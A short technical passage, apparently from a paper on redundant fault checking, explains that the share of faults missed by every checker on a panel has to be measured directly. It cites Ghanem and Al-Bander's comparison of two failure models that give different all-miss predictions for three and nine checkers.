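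The share of faults that every member of a panel misses has to be measured directly, because individual and pairwise miss rates don't determine it. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models of failure in which each checker misses 10% of faults and any two jointly miss about 4.9%. With nine checkers, one model predicts that all of them miss 4.64% of faults, and the other predicts 0.94%. With three checkers, the predictions are 4.65% and 3.20%, and it would take more than 1,000 faults to tell them apart.
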